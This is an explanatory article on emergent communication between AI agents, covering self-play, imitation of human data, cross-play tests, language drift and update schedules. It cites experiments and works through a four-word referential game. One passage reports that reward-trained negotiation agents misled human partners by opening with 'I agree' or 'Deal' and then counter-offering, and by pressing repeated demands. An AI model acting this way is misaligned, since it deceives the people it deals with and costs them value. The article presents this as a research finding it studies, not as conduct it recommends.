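# Partner populations and supervised-loss schedules for keeping self-play protocols human-compatible

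## Why do agents trained with copies of themselves become hard for people to understand?

Emergent communication is a field of machine learning that studies how artificial agents, usually neural networks, learn to exchange messages while cooperating on a task. The researcher supplies a channel for sending symbols and a reward for success, but does not assign meanings to the symbols. Galke and Raviv (2024), in *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks*, explain that the networks usually start with random parameters, so their first messages are random, and that communicative success is the main influence on later messages. Pairs of agents trained this way often reach near-perfect scores with each other, but people who try to follow their messages often cannot. *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (2026) still lists the distance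 between such languages and human understanding as a notable gap in the literature.

Agents trained with copies of themselves become hard for people to understand because a reward for success reinforces agreement between the two partners, and a private convention gets as much reward as one that outsiders share.

### The game, and two ways of learning it

Many experiments use a referential game, an idea that goes back to the philosopher David Lewis in 1969. A speaker sees a target object and sends a message about it to a listener, who has to identify the target. *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) used pairs of cartoon scenes. Both agents see the two scenes, but only the speaker knows which one is the target. The reward is 1 if the listener chooses correctly and −1 otherwise. *Towards More Human-like AI Communication* (Brandizzi, 2023)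 lists variants in which the listener has to rebuild the object from the message, or may ask for more information before choosing. The pair's protocol is the mapping from objects to messages and back.

In reward training the speaker draws a message from its own probability distribution. If the listener then picks the right object, the update makes that message more likely the next time a similar object comes up, and if the listener picks wrongly, the update makes it less likely. Lazaridou and colleagues write the quantity that training minimises as

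−r × Σ log p(mᵢ | earlier symbols, u)

where r is the reward, mᵢ is the i-th symbol of the message and u is the speaker's encoding of the pictures. No term in it refers to English, or to anything a person might understand.

Imitation uses almost the same formula, but replaces the speaker's own symbols with words people wrote and removes the reward. This leaves −Σ log p(cᵢ | earlier words, u), where cᵢ is the i-th word of a human caption. Each step, called a supervised update, makes the network more likely to produce the human caption. *On the interaction between supervision and self-play in emergent communication* (2020) trains the same networks both ways. The speaker learns to reproduce English captions, the listener learns to identify images from captions, and the two also train together on the game. In the joint training, a smooth approximation of the speaker's word choices lets the listener's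 error propagate back to the speaker's weights.

Self-play is reward training in which the agent's partner is a copy of itself or another agent learning alongside it. A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions or messages, and Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, state the goal of self-play as finding the pair of policies (π¹, π²) with the highest expected return J(π¹, π²). The method has an excellent record in chess, Go and poker. *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (2018) explains why this success does not carry over to cooperation. If self-play converges, it converges to an equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing only their own. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, every equilibrium strategy guarantees the best worst-case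 result, whoever the opponent is. Cooperative games often have several equilibria, and a strategy from one can fail badly with a partner playing a strategy from another.

### Four objects and four words

Suppose a speaker has to name four objects and has four words available. A code is perfect if each object has its own word and the listener maps each word back to the right object. The circle can take any of the four words, the square any of the remaining three, the star either of the last two, and the cross takes what is left, so there are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 perfect codes. Here are three of them, as three separate training runs might produce them:

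| Object | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| circle | ba | ba | ki |
| square | du | ki | ba |
| star | ki | mo | mo |
| cross | mo | du | du |

Each speaker and listener that trained together score 100%. When the speaker from run 1 plays with the listener from run 2, the listener picks the right object in only one case out of four. It correctly picks the circle when the speaker sends "ba", but it picks the cross for "du" (meant as the square), the square for "ki" (meant as the star), and the star for "mo" (meant as the cross).

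Two codes also agree on one object on average. Of the 24 codes, one agrees with any given code on all four objects, six agree on two, eight on one and nine on none, so the mean is (4 + 12 + 8 + 0) / 24 = 1. If training is equally likely to produce each code, strangers do no better than a listener who guesses without receiving a message. With n objects and n words, the expected agreement is still one object, so adding words and objects lowers accuracy to 1/n.

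The reward doesn't favor any one of these codes. Swapping "ba" and "du" in both the speaker and the listener leaves the outcome of every round unchanged. Hu and colleagues prove more generally that if φ is a relabelling that leaves the rules of the game unchanged, then J(π¹, π²) = J(φ(π¹), φ(π²)). Chance therefore determines which code the agents adopt. Random initial weights may make the speaker slightly more likely to send "ba" for the circle. A listener that learns to interpret "ba" as the circle then gets slightly more reward, which in turn increases the speaker's reward for sending "ba". Once the pair has settled on a code, neither agent can change a word alone without losing reward.

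Agents trained with copies of themselves develop a convention. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) gives Lewis's definition of a convention as a self-sustaining regularity that resolves a coordination problem among alternatives. Driving on the right is an example. *ConventionPlay* (2026) cites English and French, and treats conventions as compatible when agents that follow them achieve a high joint return.

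Bullard, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *Quasi-Equivalence Discovery for Zero-Shot Emergent Communication*, tested a game much like the four-word game, with five goals and small, single-layer networks. When messages were free and all goals were equally common, strangers scored 0.20, the same as chance, even with a training method designed to make them compatible, because the game lacked the information they needed to agree on what messages meant. In another version, sending messages used energy and some goals were more common than others, but many messages used the same amount of energy. Agents trained by plain self-play in that version scored 0.95 with their training partners and 0.24 with strangers. They would have done better to ignore a stranger's messages and always name the most common goal, which would have scored 0.44.

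Real experiments also leave far more room for arbitrary choices than an example with four words. Lazaridou and colleagues' reward-only speaker could send ten symbols from a vocabulary of 100, which allows 10²⁰ different messages. Agents also don't have to use one word per object. Galke and Raviv review early experiments in which speakers used the full permitted length for every message, because long messages were easier to tell apart and carried no penalty, whereas people shorten the words they use most. They also describe how unreliably such codes develop compositional structure, in which parts of a message stand for parts of its meaning, so a person may find no consistent word meanings to learn.

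### Reading a cross-play matrix

An agent's self-play score measures how well it does with the partner it trained with. Its cross-play score measures how well it does with agents from separate training runs. Its score with people measures how well it does with a human partner, ideally one who has not practised with it.

For two runs, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, define cross-play as the average over both seatings, ½ [J(π₁¹, π₂²) + J(π₂¹, π₁²)]: the first player of run 1 with the second player of run 2, and the other way round. With more runs the results go into a matrix. For the three codes above it looks like this:

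| | Listener 1 | Listener 2 | Listener 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Speaker 1** | 100% | 25% | 0% |
| **Speaker 2** | 25% | 100% | 50% |
| **Speaker 3** | 0% | 50% | 100% |

The diagonal holds the self-play scores, which average 100%. The other six cells hold the cross-play scores, which average 25%. Wolski and colleagues treat the difference, here 75 points, as a sign of how heavily agents rely on arbitrary conventions. A single cell is weak evidence. Runs 2 and 3, for example, agree on half the objects by luck, so a researcher who had trained only those two would have overestimated how well separately trained agents coordinate.

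Hu and colleagues published a matrix of this kind for Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see their partner's cards but not their own. Players give each other a limited number of hints and share a score of at most 25 points. The researchers trained twelve agents with one self-play method, using four network designs and three random seeds for each. The agents averaged 23.97 points with their training partners and 2.52 with agents from other runs. One agent hinted a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner from another run took the hint to mean "play your second card".

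Not every task produces this pattern. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), driving agents from five independent runs did about as well with agents from other runs as with copies of themselves. There are probably fewer equally good ways to drive than to assign meanings to arbitrary symbols. The paper scores human realism separately from driving success, which is sensible because agents can be compatible with each other and still drive unlike people.

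### Three kinds of language drift

Many researchers start with a network that already imitates human language instead of a randomly initialized one. Reward training can then move its messages away from human usage, which is called language drift. Lazaridou and colleagues distinguish three forms of drift and give a measure for each.

Structural drift occurs when messages stop being fluent or grammatical. After reward training with nothing to keep its output in English, one captioning network described a picture as "it is camping camping [...] camping". This drift is measured by the log probability of the message under a language model trained on human text, which fell from about −9 for the captioning network before reward training to −442 afterwards.

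In semantic drift, the message may read well, but its literal meaning no longer fits the object. One speaker in the same experiments used "tree" for the ground. Lazaridou and colleagues detect this by computing the log probability of the message under a model that also receives the target picture, or, where human captions exist, by counting the words the message shares with them. A correct but unusual description scores lower on the word count because captions don't cover everything true of the picture.

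Toy games with a fixed target language allow a more direct check. *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (2020) scores the task and the language separately. The task score measures how well the listener reconstructs the object, and the language score measures how many of the speaker's words match the target language. The scores can differ because a listener may reconstruct some objects correctly from wrong messages. In the four-word game, if people happened to use the code of run 1, the agents of run 2 would have a task score of 100% and a language score of 25%.

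In pragmatic drift, the speaker relies on its partner reading a message in a way that a person would not. In one test round, the speaker sent "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures, so a person could only guess. The listener that had trained with this speaker picked the right picture, so the sentence conveyed something beyond its English meaning, perhaps that the hat was yellow or that the picture was darker. As a proxy for this drift, Lazaridou and colleagues subtract the success rate of human listeners from that of the agent listener. The gap is largest for their reward-only speaker, which succeeds 98% of the time with its own listener and 50% of the time, no better than chance, with people.

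This is the hardest of the three to catch, because the sentence is good English, is true of the target, and passes the text-based measures. Lazaridou and colleagues isolated it by letting a speaker choose only among captions that people had written for the target picture. The difference between agent and human listeners still rose from −4 to +8 points as reward training was applied to more parts of the two networks.

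### When machines agree and people do not understand

Two agents can earn a perfect self-play score while interpreting the same messages differently. In *Successful Misunderstandings* (Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues, 2025), pairs of simple agents played a game with two states, red and green, and two actions, opening or closing a switch. Neither agent knew which action suited which state, and the speaker never saw what the listener did. Across 1,000 repetitions the pairs reached the maximum reward, yet in about half of the rounds the listener took an action the speaker would not have taken on receiving the same signal. This can happen because each agent keeps separate records for speaking and listening. Agent A can send "ka" for red and get the right response from B, while B sends "ka" for green and gets the right response from A. When a third agent joined, only the pairs that had interpreted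 signals the same way recovered full success, and the average reward recovered to only 0.80 out of 1.

Cross-play exposes conventions of this kind with little effort. But the agents in a cross-play matrix share a reward, a training method and usually much of their design, so they can also share habits that no person has. In one version of Bullard and colleagues' energy-cost game, for example, each message took a different amount of energy, and a single code was best for every agent. It used the lowest-energy message for the most common goal, the next lowest for the next most common, and so on. The best self-play agents scored 0.96 with agents they had not trained with. A person who did not know how much energy each message took would have no way to work out that code, and the reported tests pair networks only with other networks.

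Hu and colleagues tested an existing self-play bot with people in the card game Hanabi. The bot had achieved high scores with other bots, 23.99 with itself and 20.99 with bots that differed only in their random seed. Twenty members of a board-game club, who were familiar with Hanabi but not experts, averaged 9.15 with it and lost all their lives in 85% of games. Weak human play can't fully explain this, because the same people did clearly better with a bot trained by other-play, a method that randomly relabels a game's interchangeable parts. Twenty games per bot is a small sample, but the drop from 20.99 to 9.15 is large.

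Fukushima and Puphal looked for the specific conventions that agents lack. For every card played, they computed the chance of failure from the literal content of the hints and the visible cards, then compared it with how often such plays failed. Plays that fail less often than the literal information predicts suggest that the partners share some further understanding. Their strongest agents averaged 24.16 points, against 18.52 in the human games, but the human players' failure rate was further below the literal prediction, by 26.2 percentage points against the agents' 21.7. The difference was among the largest for hints that touch one card in order to recommend another. On plays that followed a colour hint of this type, people beat the prediction by 61 percentage points and the agents by 14. These players came from an online community that publishes and teaches its own system of hints. A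 casual player might not follow those hints either, so "human-compatible" means compatible with a particular group of people.

Testing agents with more varied machine partners does not show whether they can work with people. Cross-play experiments usually change only the random seed, so Wolski and colleagues also changed details of the code, as independent programmers would. Across the eleven versions that learned the game well enough, agents that had not trained together scored 4.89 when paired within a version and 4.85 when paired between versions. This suggests that changing the seed is a reasonable stand-in for independent programmers, at least in the one game and with the one method they tried. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) has separate entries for self-play, cross-play, cross-play with agents from other training methods, tests with human proxies (models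 that stand in for people) and tests with actual people. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) still leaves the question of whether cross-play rankings also hold with human partners to a planned study.

Researchers can train an agent with many partners, or with deliberately varied ones, so that a code shared with only one partner is no longer enough. In the four-word game, a larger group that must all understand one another would settle on a common code, but that code would still be one of 24 and would match a person's on one object in four, on average, unless something about the partners or the game favoured human habits. Researchers can also add human data to the updates, which gives the agent direct information about the code people use. In the same game, one recorded human word cuts the 24 possible codes to six, two words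 cut them to two, and three words fix the code. Recorded examples constrain an agent much less in English, because they cover only a small part of what it may need to express, and the reward still favours private agreements for the rest. Supervised self-play (S2P) combines supervised updates on recorded examples with self-play updates, and its results depend on the order and proportion of the two.

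## Should imitation of human data come before or after self-play?

Imitation should come first, according to the experiments that compared the two orders directly. Some researchers in emergent communication had planned the reverse, in which agents would invent their own language and later training would translate it into a human one. Ryan Lowe, Abhinav Gupta and colleagues tested that plan in 2020 in *On the interaction between supervision and self-play in emergent communication*, the paper that introduced the term supervised self-play. They asked which order makes better use of a fixed number of human examples, because these are slow and expensive to collect.

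### Two games and two orders

In the object-reconstruction game, the speaker sees an object with six properties, such as colour and shape. Each property takes one of ten values, so there are a million possible objects. The speaker sends six words from a vocabulary of 60, and the listener has to rebuild the object from them. A program, not human speakers, supplies the target language by giving each of the 60 values its own word, so a message lists the object's values. The agents are linear networks with two layers and 200 hidden units.

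The image game is closer to ordinary language. The speaker describes a photograph and the listener must pick it out from nine distractors, so random guessing succeeds 10% of the time. The target language is English, taken from captions in two public photo collections, but the agents have only 100 words, and the researchers dropped any caption in which more than 30% of the words fell outside that vocabulary.

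With self-play first, the agents play until their score stops improving, then imitate the examples until the listener stops improving on held-out examples. With imitation first, the order is reversed, and the examples count as seed data. Lowe and colleagues also tried splitting the examples, so that the agents used some early, alongside self-play, and the rest afterwards. Every final test gave the listener target-language messages about items it had not seen in training. For the object game, the researchers counted the examples an agent needed to reach 95% accuracy, and for the image game they measured accuracy after 10,000 examples.

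In both games, agents did best when they used all the examples before self-play. In the object game, the number of examples needed fell sharply as more of them were used before self-play. Self-play gave agents an advantage over imitation alone only when they had first imitated at least 17 examples. The researchers estimate that a person who knew the language was compositional, and could choose which examples to see, might learn all of it from 14.

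No person took part in these tests. The listener's partner was a stored caption, used as a human proxy, in the image game and a program in the object game. The tests measure whether the agent understands messages in the target language, but not whether people would understand the agent's own messages. Each round ends after one message, and none of the networks was pretrained on large amounts of text.

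### Three explanations, with uneven evidence

Lowe and colleagues explain the result partly by the difficulty of inventing a language. If the speaker's messages have nothing to do with the target, the listener does best to ignore them, and while the listener ignores them, the speaker gains nothing by making them informative. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium. Randomly initialised agents start close to it and have to coordinate by luck many times to escape. A few human examples give both agents a working code to start from. This explanation is plausible, but its support comes from earlier work, not a new experiment. It also can't be the whole explanation, because in the smallest version of the object game the agents consistently found a working code by themselves, and starting with self-play still went badly.

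Invented languages also differ from the target language. In the image game, the researchers trained two groups of 50 agents, one with 1,000 captions before self-play and the other with 10,000, then trained one new agent per group to copy it. Both copies understood agents from their own group that they had not learned from, but the copy from the 10,000-caption group did much better with English captions. So more human data brings the shared language closer to English. However, the experiment varied the amount of data, not whether it came before or after self-play. Lowe and colleagues speculate that the languages differ because artificial and human languages develop under different pressures.

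The best-supported explanation is that late imitation leaves the agent with parts of two languages that don't fit together. Lowe and colleagues isolated this problem by removing the other two. They skipped self-play and wrote a program that produced 50 ideal languages for the object game, each with the same structure as the target, with one word per value and a consistent order of properties. The languages differed only in which word went with which value and in the order of the properties. They trained an agent on these languages and then corrected it with examples of the target. To reach 95% accuracy, it still needed three times as many examples as an agent copied from 50 others that had used all their examples before self-play.

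This result is striking, but the test may disadvantage invented languages more than it appears to. A network that learns to imitate 50 conflicting codes at once may learn something close to their average, and the average of many random pairings contains very little information. The 50 languages had structure, but the network may not have learned it from this kind of training.

A smaller experiment shows what goes wrong inside one agent. It reduced the object game to one property with ten values and ten words, and supplied examples for only some of the words. When the examples came first, self-play then gave the remaining words sensible meanings. When self-play came first, the examples corrected only the words they contained. The agent then gave the same value for different words and could no longer solve the task it had solved before the correction.

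The difference arises because a supervised update covers only the recorded examples, whereas the self-play reward depends on every object the agents meet. The supervised update therefore doesn't penalize a new meaning for one word that conflicts with the old meaning of another. In self-play, if the agents already use human words for some objects, they earn reward for those objects, and the easiest way to earn more is to find words for the rest.

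### What order is worth in the four-word game

The four-word game provides an idealised case in which the size of this effect can be calculated. Suppose people use the code from run 1, and the agents get human examples for "ba" (circle), "du" (square) and "ki" (star), but none for "mo" (cross).

If the human examples come first, the human code is the only one that keeps all three taught words and earns the full reward, so self-play teaches the agents to use "mo" for the cross. The listener then understands a person 100% of the time.

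If self-play comes first, the agents settle on one of the 24 codes by chance. Imitation then moves "ba", "du" and "ki" to their human meanings, while "mo" keeps its meaning from self-play, which is the cross in one run out of four. Average accuracy with a person is (3 + ¼) / 4, or 81%. A listener that learned the three words and guessed at "mo" would have the same average, so self-play did not improve it. In the other three runs, the listener now maps two words to the same object, and the pair loses a quarter of its rounds in a game that it used to win every time.

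The same calculation for other numbers of taught words gives these average accuracies with a human speaker:

| Words taught | Imitation only | Self-play, then imitation | Imitation, then self-play |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 1 | 44% | 44% | 50% |
| 2 | 63% | 63% | 75% |
| 3 | 81% | 81% | 100% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Suppose k of n words are taught, where k is less than n. Imitation first gives an average score of (k + 1) / n, because self-play matches an average of one remaining word to its human meaning by luck, however many remain. Self-play first gives an average of [k + (n − k) / n] / n. Imitation first therefore scores higher by k / n², which is always less than the value of one word, 1 / n.

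In a game this simple, the order makes little difference to a human partner. With ten words and four of them taught, a person would succeed 50% of the time with an agent that imitated first and 46% with one that imitated last. The order matters far more when the agents play with each other. If imitation comes last, each of the six remaining objects keeps its old word, but there is a 40% chance that the word is one of the four that now have a human meaning. The agents' success rate with each other therefore falls to (4 + 3.6) / 10, or 76%, compared with 100% if imitation comes first.

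Small error rates compound when a message has several parts. Suppose a message describes six properties, each with ten possible words, and the examples cover nine of the ten words for every property. A listener corrected late gets each property right 91% of the time, so it gets all six right only 57% of the time (0.91⁶), while a listener that imitated first gets all six right every time. This may partly explain why order mattered so much in the object game.

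These sums assume that correcting one word leaves the others unchanged and that the learner can't reason by exclusion. In a real network the words share weights, so correcting one may shift the rest. And a person who knew that every object has its own word would work out "mo" from the other three, whichever order the lessons came in. Similarly, Lowe and colleagues argue that an agent could, in theory, learn the general rules of language from many invented languages, then use human examples to rule out the candidate languages that don't fit. They suggest Bayesian methods for this, and note that the usual ways of fine-tuning on language don't do it. The case for imitation first therefore depends partly on how current networks learn from examples.

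### When self-play came first and helped

Several groups have found that networks trained first on invented languages later learned human language better. Li, Ponti and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Communication Pretraining for Few-Shot Machine Translation*, describe their work as going in the opposite direction to that of Lowe and colleagues. They trained two separate pairs of agents to pick out one photograph from 256, without any captions. They then joined the listener from one pair to the speaker from the other with a small module called an adapter, and trained the result to translate between two human languages. A penalty that faded over the course of this training held the weights near their self-play values.

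The gains were large in relative terms, though the translations were still very poor. On BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by the word sequences it shares with a reference, German to English rose from 4.33 to 10.08 and English to German from 4.28 to 8.44 with 500 sentence pairs. Some of the gain came from the adapter, which by itself raised English to German from 4.28 to 5.21. A fairer comparison uses the adapter in both networks, where self-play raised the score from 5.21 to 7.52.

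In the test most relevant to whether an outsider could follow the protocol, Li and colleagues froze everything the network had learned in the image game and trained only the adapter. The BLEU score was 0. The game had taught the network something that made translation easier to learn, but its invented messages were no use as German or English, even with the trained adapter in between. It is unclear what carried over. Knowledge of the visual world should have helped more with picture captions than with parliamentary text, but the gains on captions were no bigger.

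A related method discards the agents and keeps only their messages. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Linking Emergent and Natural Languages via Corpus Transfer*, had a trained speaker describe millions of photographs in its invented language, then trained a new network first on those messages and then on a small amount of human text. They report that pretraining on two million invented words or word pieces lowered perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next word, by an average of 24.6% across ten human languages, compared with no such pretraining.

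Most of this benefit doesn't depend on what the messages mean. Pretraining on meaningless sequences of matched brackets also lowered perplexity, though usually by about the same amount or less. Shuffling the words within each invented message reduced the benefit only a little. For Romanian, perplexity was 265 without pretraining, 198 with the invented messages and 211 with the shuffled ones, so shuffling kept about four-fifths of the gain. Self-play did contribute something, because pretraining on messages from an untrained speaker raised perplexity to 313.

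Captioning is a better test of meaning because the network has to connect words with pictures. Yao and colleagues trained a network to produce captions in the agents' invented language, then fine-tuned it on 5,000 English captions. This pretraining raised its score on CIDEr, which compares captions with human ones, from 30.8 to 35.7. Pretraining on English captions instead gave 48.0, and with the full set of about 500,000 English captions, the invented ones made almost no difference. They transferred only the part of the network that processes the picture, because including the part that generates the messages made the results worse.

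*XferBench* (Boldt and Mortensen, 2024) turned the method into a standard benchmark that prevents any transfer of word meanings. After training a network on an invented language, the benchmark resets the layers that connect each word to the network's internal representation, then trains the network on human text. Pretraining on human languages worked best, while most of the invented languages did about as well as sequences of brackets. In a translation test with less data and a lower learning rate, five of the six invented languages left the network worse off than no pretraining.

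Better-tuned games narrow the gap somewhat. Boldt and Mortensen (2025), in *Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language*, searched for game settings that score well on the same benchmark. They recommend vocabularies of about 10,000 words, where many experiments use fewer than 100. Their best languages outscored Hindi, an unexplained outlier among the human languages, but scored well below the others tested. "Human-like" in the title means statistically similar to human language, so a language could get the top score on this benchmark even if people couldn't understand it. *A Review of the Applications of Deep Learning-Based Emergent Communication* (2024) also called for rigorous comparisons with alternatives that need fewer resources, such as ordinary synthetic data and pretraining on another human language.

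These results fit with the advice to imitate first. Self-play without human data can give a network useful internal representations, but there is little evidence that it produces a protocol people can understand. *Self-play for Data Efficient Language Acquisition* (2020) even found that the invented word meanings did not carry over between speaking and listening, so an agent could not be relied on to understand the words it used when speaking. The pretraining studies compare self-play first with no self-play. None of them trains a second network on the same human data before self-play, so they don't show which order is better.

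The evidence is still somewhat mixed. In the object game, self-play first did no better than imitation alone, while Li and colleagues found that it clearly helped translation networks. The most likely reason is that the object-game agents kept playing the same game with the same words, so imitation then had to correct every meaning they had invented. The translation networks moved to a new task with a new vocabulary, so no old meanings competed with the new ones. The object game is the closer match for an agent that has to talk to people in the game it trained on.

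### Imitation first does not make self-play harmless

In *Learning to translate by learning to communicate*, Downey, Zhou and colleagues (2022) trained a model on human language before self-play, at a larger scale. They started from mBART, a network pretrained on text in 25 languages, and trained it to caption pictures in English. The model then played an image game in English and a second language, with a penalty that kept its wording close to that of a language model. Finally, it was trained to translate using sentence pairs that it had partly generated itself.

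In one version of the game, the speaker had to express an English caption in one of the two languages. The best of three runs scored higher than the same network without the game for all four language pairs. The largest gain was for Nepali, from 3.60 to 4.14 BLEU, and the smallest was for German, from 22.39 to 22.42. In the other version, the speaker saw only the picture, and the score for Sinhala fell from 2.95 to 0.04. Downey and colleagues suspect that the speaker learned to use picture representations that differed from the text representations it needed for translation. They did not run the reverse order, so their experiments are not a second test of the order result.

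Lowe and colleagues saw a milder version of the problem in their own image game. Self-play undid some of what the agents had learned from the captions, and agents that switched once from imitation to self-play did worse than agents that kept going back to training on the captions.

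## How should imitation and self-play updates alternate?

Agents should keep returning to the human data during self-play instead of imitating it only once. Lowe and colleagues found that this worked much better in their image game, and that the various ways of returning to the data differed only slightly. Other researchers changed what the agents imitate, or periodically reset the network's weights, with mixed results.

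### The schedules as algorithms

A schedule sets the order, frequency and proportion of supervised and self-play updates. *On the interaction between supervision and self-play in emergent communication* compares five schedules that use human data from the start:

1. Supervised, then self-play: this is the imitation-first order from the earlier experiments, in which both agents switch to self-play once and never return to the examples.
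2. Random choice: before each update, the program draws a 1 with probability q and a 0 otherwise. A 1 leads to one supervised update and a 0 to one self-play update.
3. Fixed blocks: after an initial phase of imitation, the agents repeat a cycle of l self-play updates followed by m supervised updates.
4. Fixed blocks with a frozen speaker: the cycle is the same, but the speaker's weights stay fixed after the initial imitation, so only the listener goes on learning.
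5. Fixed blocks with random freezing: the program freezes the speaker with probability r, during both kinds of update. Otherwise both agents learn.

The researchers set q to 0.75, so three out of four updates were supervised on average, and set r to 0.5. For the fixed blocks, they tried 30 to 50 self-play updates at a time and 1 to 70 supervised updates.

### Stopping after one supervised phase, or going back

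In the image game, agents that switched once from imitation to self-play did much worse than agents on any of the other four schedules. Freezing the speaker helped slightly and made training converge sooner. The remaining differences were small, and Lowe and colleagues doubted that the same ranking would hold in another domain.

That caution is sensible, partly because the schedules were not tuned equally. For each schedule, the researchers kept the model that did best on held-out captions, but they tried several lengths for the fixed blocks and only one value of q for random choice. A small advantage for one schedule could come from the extra attempts.

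This result is compatible with the advice to put human data first. The experiments on order varied when the agents first received the examples, whereas the schedule comparison made all the examples available from the start and varied whether the agents used them again. The agents should therefore imitate all the data first, then rehearse it while they play.

Lowe and colleagues suggest that freezing helps because it limits language drift in each round of self-play. Freezing the speaker also has an advantage on the test, which scores only the listener. A frozen speaker has learned to caption photographs and can't change how it describes them, so the listener keeps training on roughly English messages. However, the speaker never learns which descriptions help its listener. Agents trained this way did poorly in self-play, so the researchers tried random freezing. They did not test how well people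 understood any of the speakers.

### Why the target-language score falls before it rises

Lowe and colleagues also tracked agents on the fixed-block schedule during training, plotting the pair's success in self-play against its performance in the target language. Most self-play blocks lowered the target-language score, but the next supervised block more than reversed the drop, so the score rose over the whole run.

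In the four-word game, self-play can lower the score with people before a supervised block raises it above what imitation alone achieves. Suppose again that people use the code from run 1 and that the human examples cover every word except "mo" (cross), so a listener trained only by imitation scores 81% with a person. During self-play the pair settles on "mo" for the cross but, because the words share weights, also swaps "du" and "ki". The agents then score 100% with each other and 50% with a person. The next supervised block corrects "du" and "ki". It contains no example that would change "mo", so the listener keeps that word's meaning and scores 100% with a person.

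The recovery requires examples of the words that drifted. If only "ba" and "du" had examples, self-play could settle on "ki" for the cross and "mo" for the star, and no number of supervised blocks would correct those meanings.

Lowe and colleagues describe self-play as a regulariser, which stops a network from fitting its training examples too narrowly. Many languages are consistent with a limited set of captions, and many let the agents win the game, but fewer do both. Alternating the updates moves the agents between these two requirements until they nearly meet both. In support of this, agents trained in alternating blocks did better than agents trained only by imitation, with both 1,000 and 10,000 captions. But no experiment in the paper compares self-play with an ordinary regulariser, so the benefit may not be specific to self-play.

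Because of the zig-zag, an agent saved at the end of a self-play block will usually understand people less well than the same agent saved one supervised block later.

### The negotiation study of 2017

Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (*Deal or No Deal?*, 2017) had already alternated the two kinds of update in a harder task, and they tested their agents with people. Two players negotiate in English over how to divide five to seven books, hats and balls. Each player has private values for the items that total 10 points, and both get zero if they fail to agree. The other games in this section are purely cooperative, but here the players' interests partly conflict.

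Lewis and colleagues trained a network to imitate 5,808 dialogues from workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing site, then had it negotiate with a frozen copy of itself. The learner updated its weights after each conversation according to the points it had won. They kept the partner fixed because updating both agents had led to "divergence from human language", but they give no scores for training both.

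Lowe and colleagues cite this study as the source of their frozen-speaker schedule, but in the study both negotiators speak and listen, and only the learner's partner was frozen. The frozen partner gave the learner a stable audience that still reacted in a roughly human way. The learner could still change how it spoke, so the study is not evidence for freezing the agent whose messages people will read.

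Lewis and colleagues made one supervised update after every four reward updates to keep the learner's language from drifting. Training used 4,086 simulated conversations, which implies about 1,000 supervised updates. The ratio understates the influence of the human data because the supervised updates had a higher learning rate, 0.5 compared with 0.1 for reward updates. The learning rate scales the size of each step. The paper doesn't test other ratios or report a version without supervised updates, so it doesn't show how much those updates contributed.

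The researchers also tested a planning method that needs no further training. The agent drafts ten messages, simulates five continuations of the conversation for each, and sends the one with the highest expected score. The human partners believed they were negotiating with other people. The table gives each agent's average points, first against the imitation-only agent and then with people.

| Agent | Against the imitation-only agent | With people, all dialogues | With people, agreed deals only | Deals agreed with people |
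| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation only | 5.4 | 4.7 | 6.2 | 76.5% |
| Imitation and planning | 7.3 | 5.2 | 7.1 | 72.1% |
| Reward training | 7.1 | 4.3 | 6.4 | 67.3% |
| Reward training and planning | 8.3 | 4.6 | 8.0 | 57.2% |

Reward training raised the score against the simulated partner from 5.4 to 7.1 but lowered it with people from 4.7 to 4.3. Lewis and colleagues claim that their reward-trained agents outperformed the imitation-only agent in negotiations with people, but this is true only of completed deals. When failed negotiations count as zero, even the reward-trained agent that also planned did not outperform the imitation-only agent. Planning alone gave the best result with people, and adding reward training lowered that score by 0.6 points.

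Human partners also did worse with a reward-trained agent than with an imitation-only one. The reward-trained agent and its partner earned a combined 9.3 points on average, compared with 10.5 for the imitation-only agent and its partner.

Lewis and colleagues trace the failures to aggressive tactics. The agents often repeated the same demand in new words, which worked on the imitation-only partner, but people preferred to walk away with nothing. The agent with both reward training and planning sometimes opened a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counter-offer. This resembles pragmatic drift, because the message is good English but a person draws the wrong conclusion from it. The researchers think the agent learned this from the human data, where such openings usually come at the end of a negotiation and are rarely followed by more bargaining.

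Perplexity on human-written messages showed little sign of this, rising only from 5.47 to 5.86 after reward training. Lewis and colleagues point out that such a rise could reflect different bargaining decisions as well as worse English. The learner's wording therefore stayed fairly close to the human data, but its bargaining suited a simulated partner that gave in more easily than people do.

### Imitating a recent copy instead of the human data

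Rehearsal has a drawback: the human examples may be few, noisy or only loosely related to the task. *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* proposes a schedule that uses them only at the beginning. The idea comes from iterated learning, a model in cognitive science of how a language changes as each generation learns it from the one before. The method works in cycles:

1. The student starts as a network that has already learned from human data.
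2. The program copies the student. The copy, called the teacher, trains on the task for k₁ updates and may begin to drift.
3. The teacher produces messages for a set of task inputs, always choosing its most probable words.
4. The student imitates those messages for k₂ updates. The student listener then practises with the new student speaker.
5. The program copies the improved student to make the next teacher, and the cycle repeats.

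The student has only a limited number of steps to learn from the teacher, so it should pick up regular patterns more easily than the erratic ones the teacher has just acquired. In experiments, the task score stopped improving early on when each student was restarted from the original network, although that would seem safer.

One study varied the lengths of the teacher's self-play phase and the student's imitation phase in a small object game with 3,125 possible objects, ten of which had human-style labels. For every imitation length, a medium amount of teacher training worked best. With too little, imitation keeps interrupting the learning of the task, and with too much, the teacher has already drifted by the time the student copies it. Long imitation phases did no harm when the student copied the teacher's most probable words, although they were expected to pass on more of the teacher's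 drift. They did harm when the student copied the teacher's full probabilities instead.

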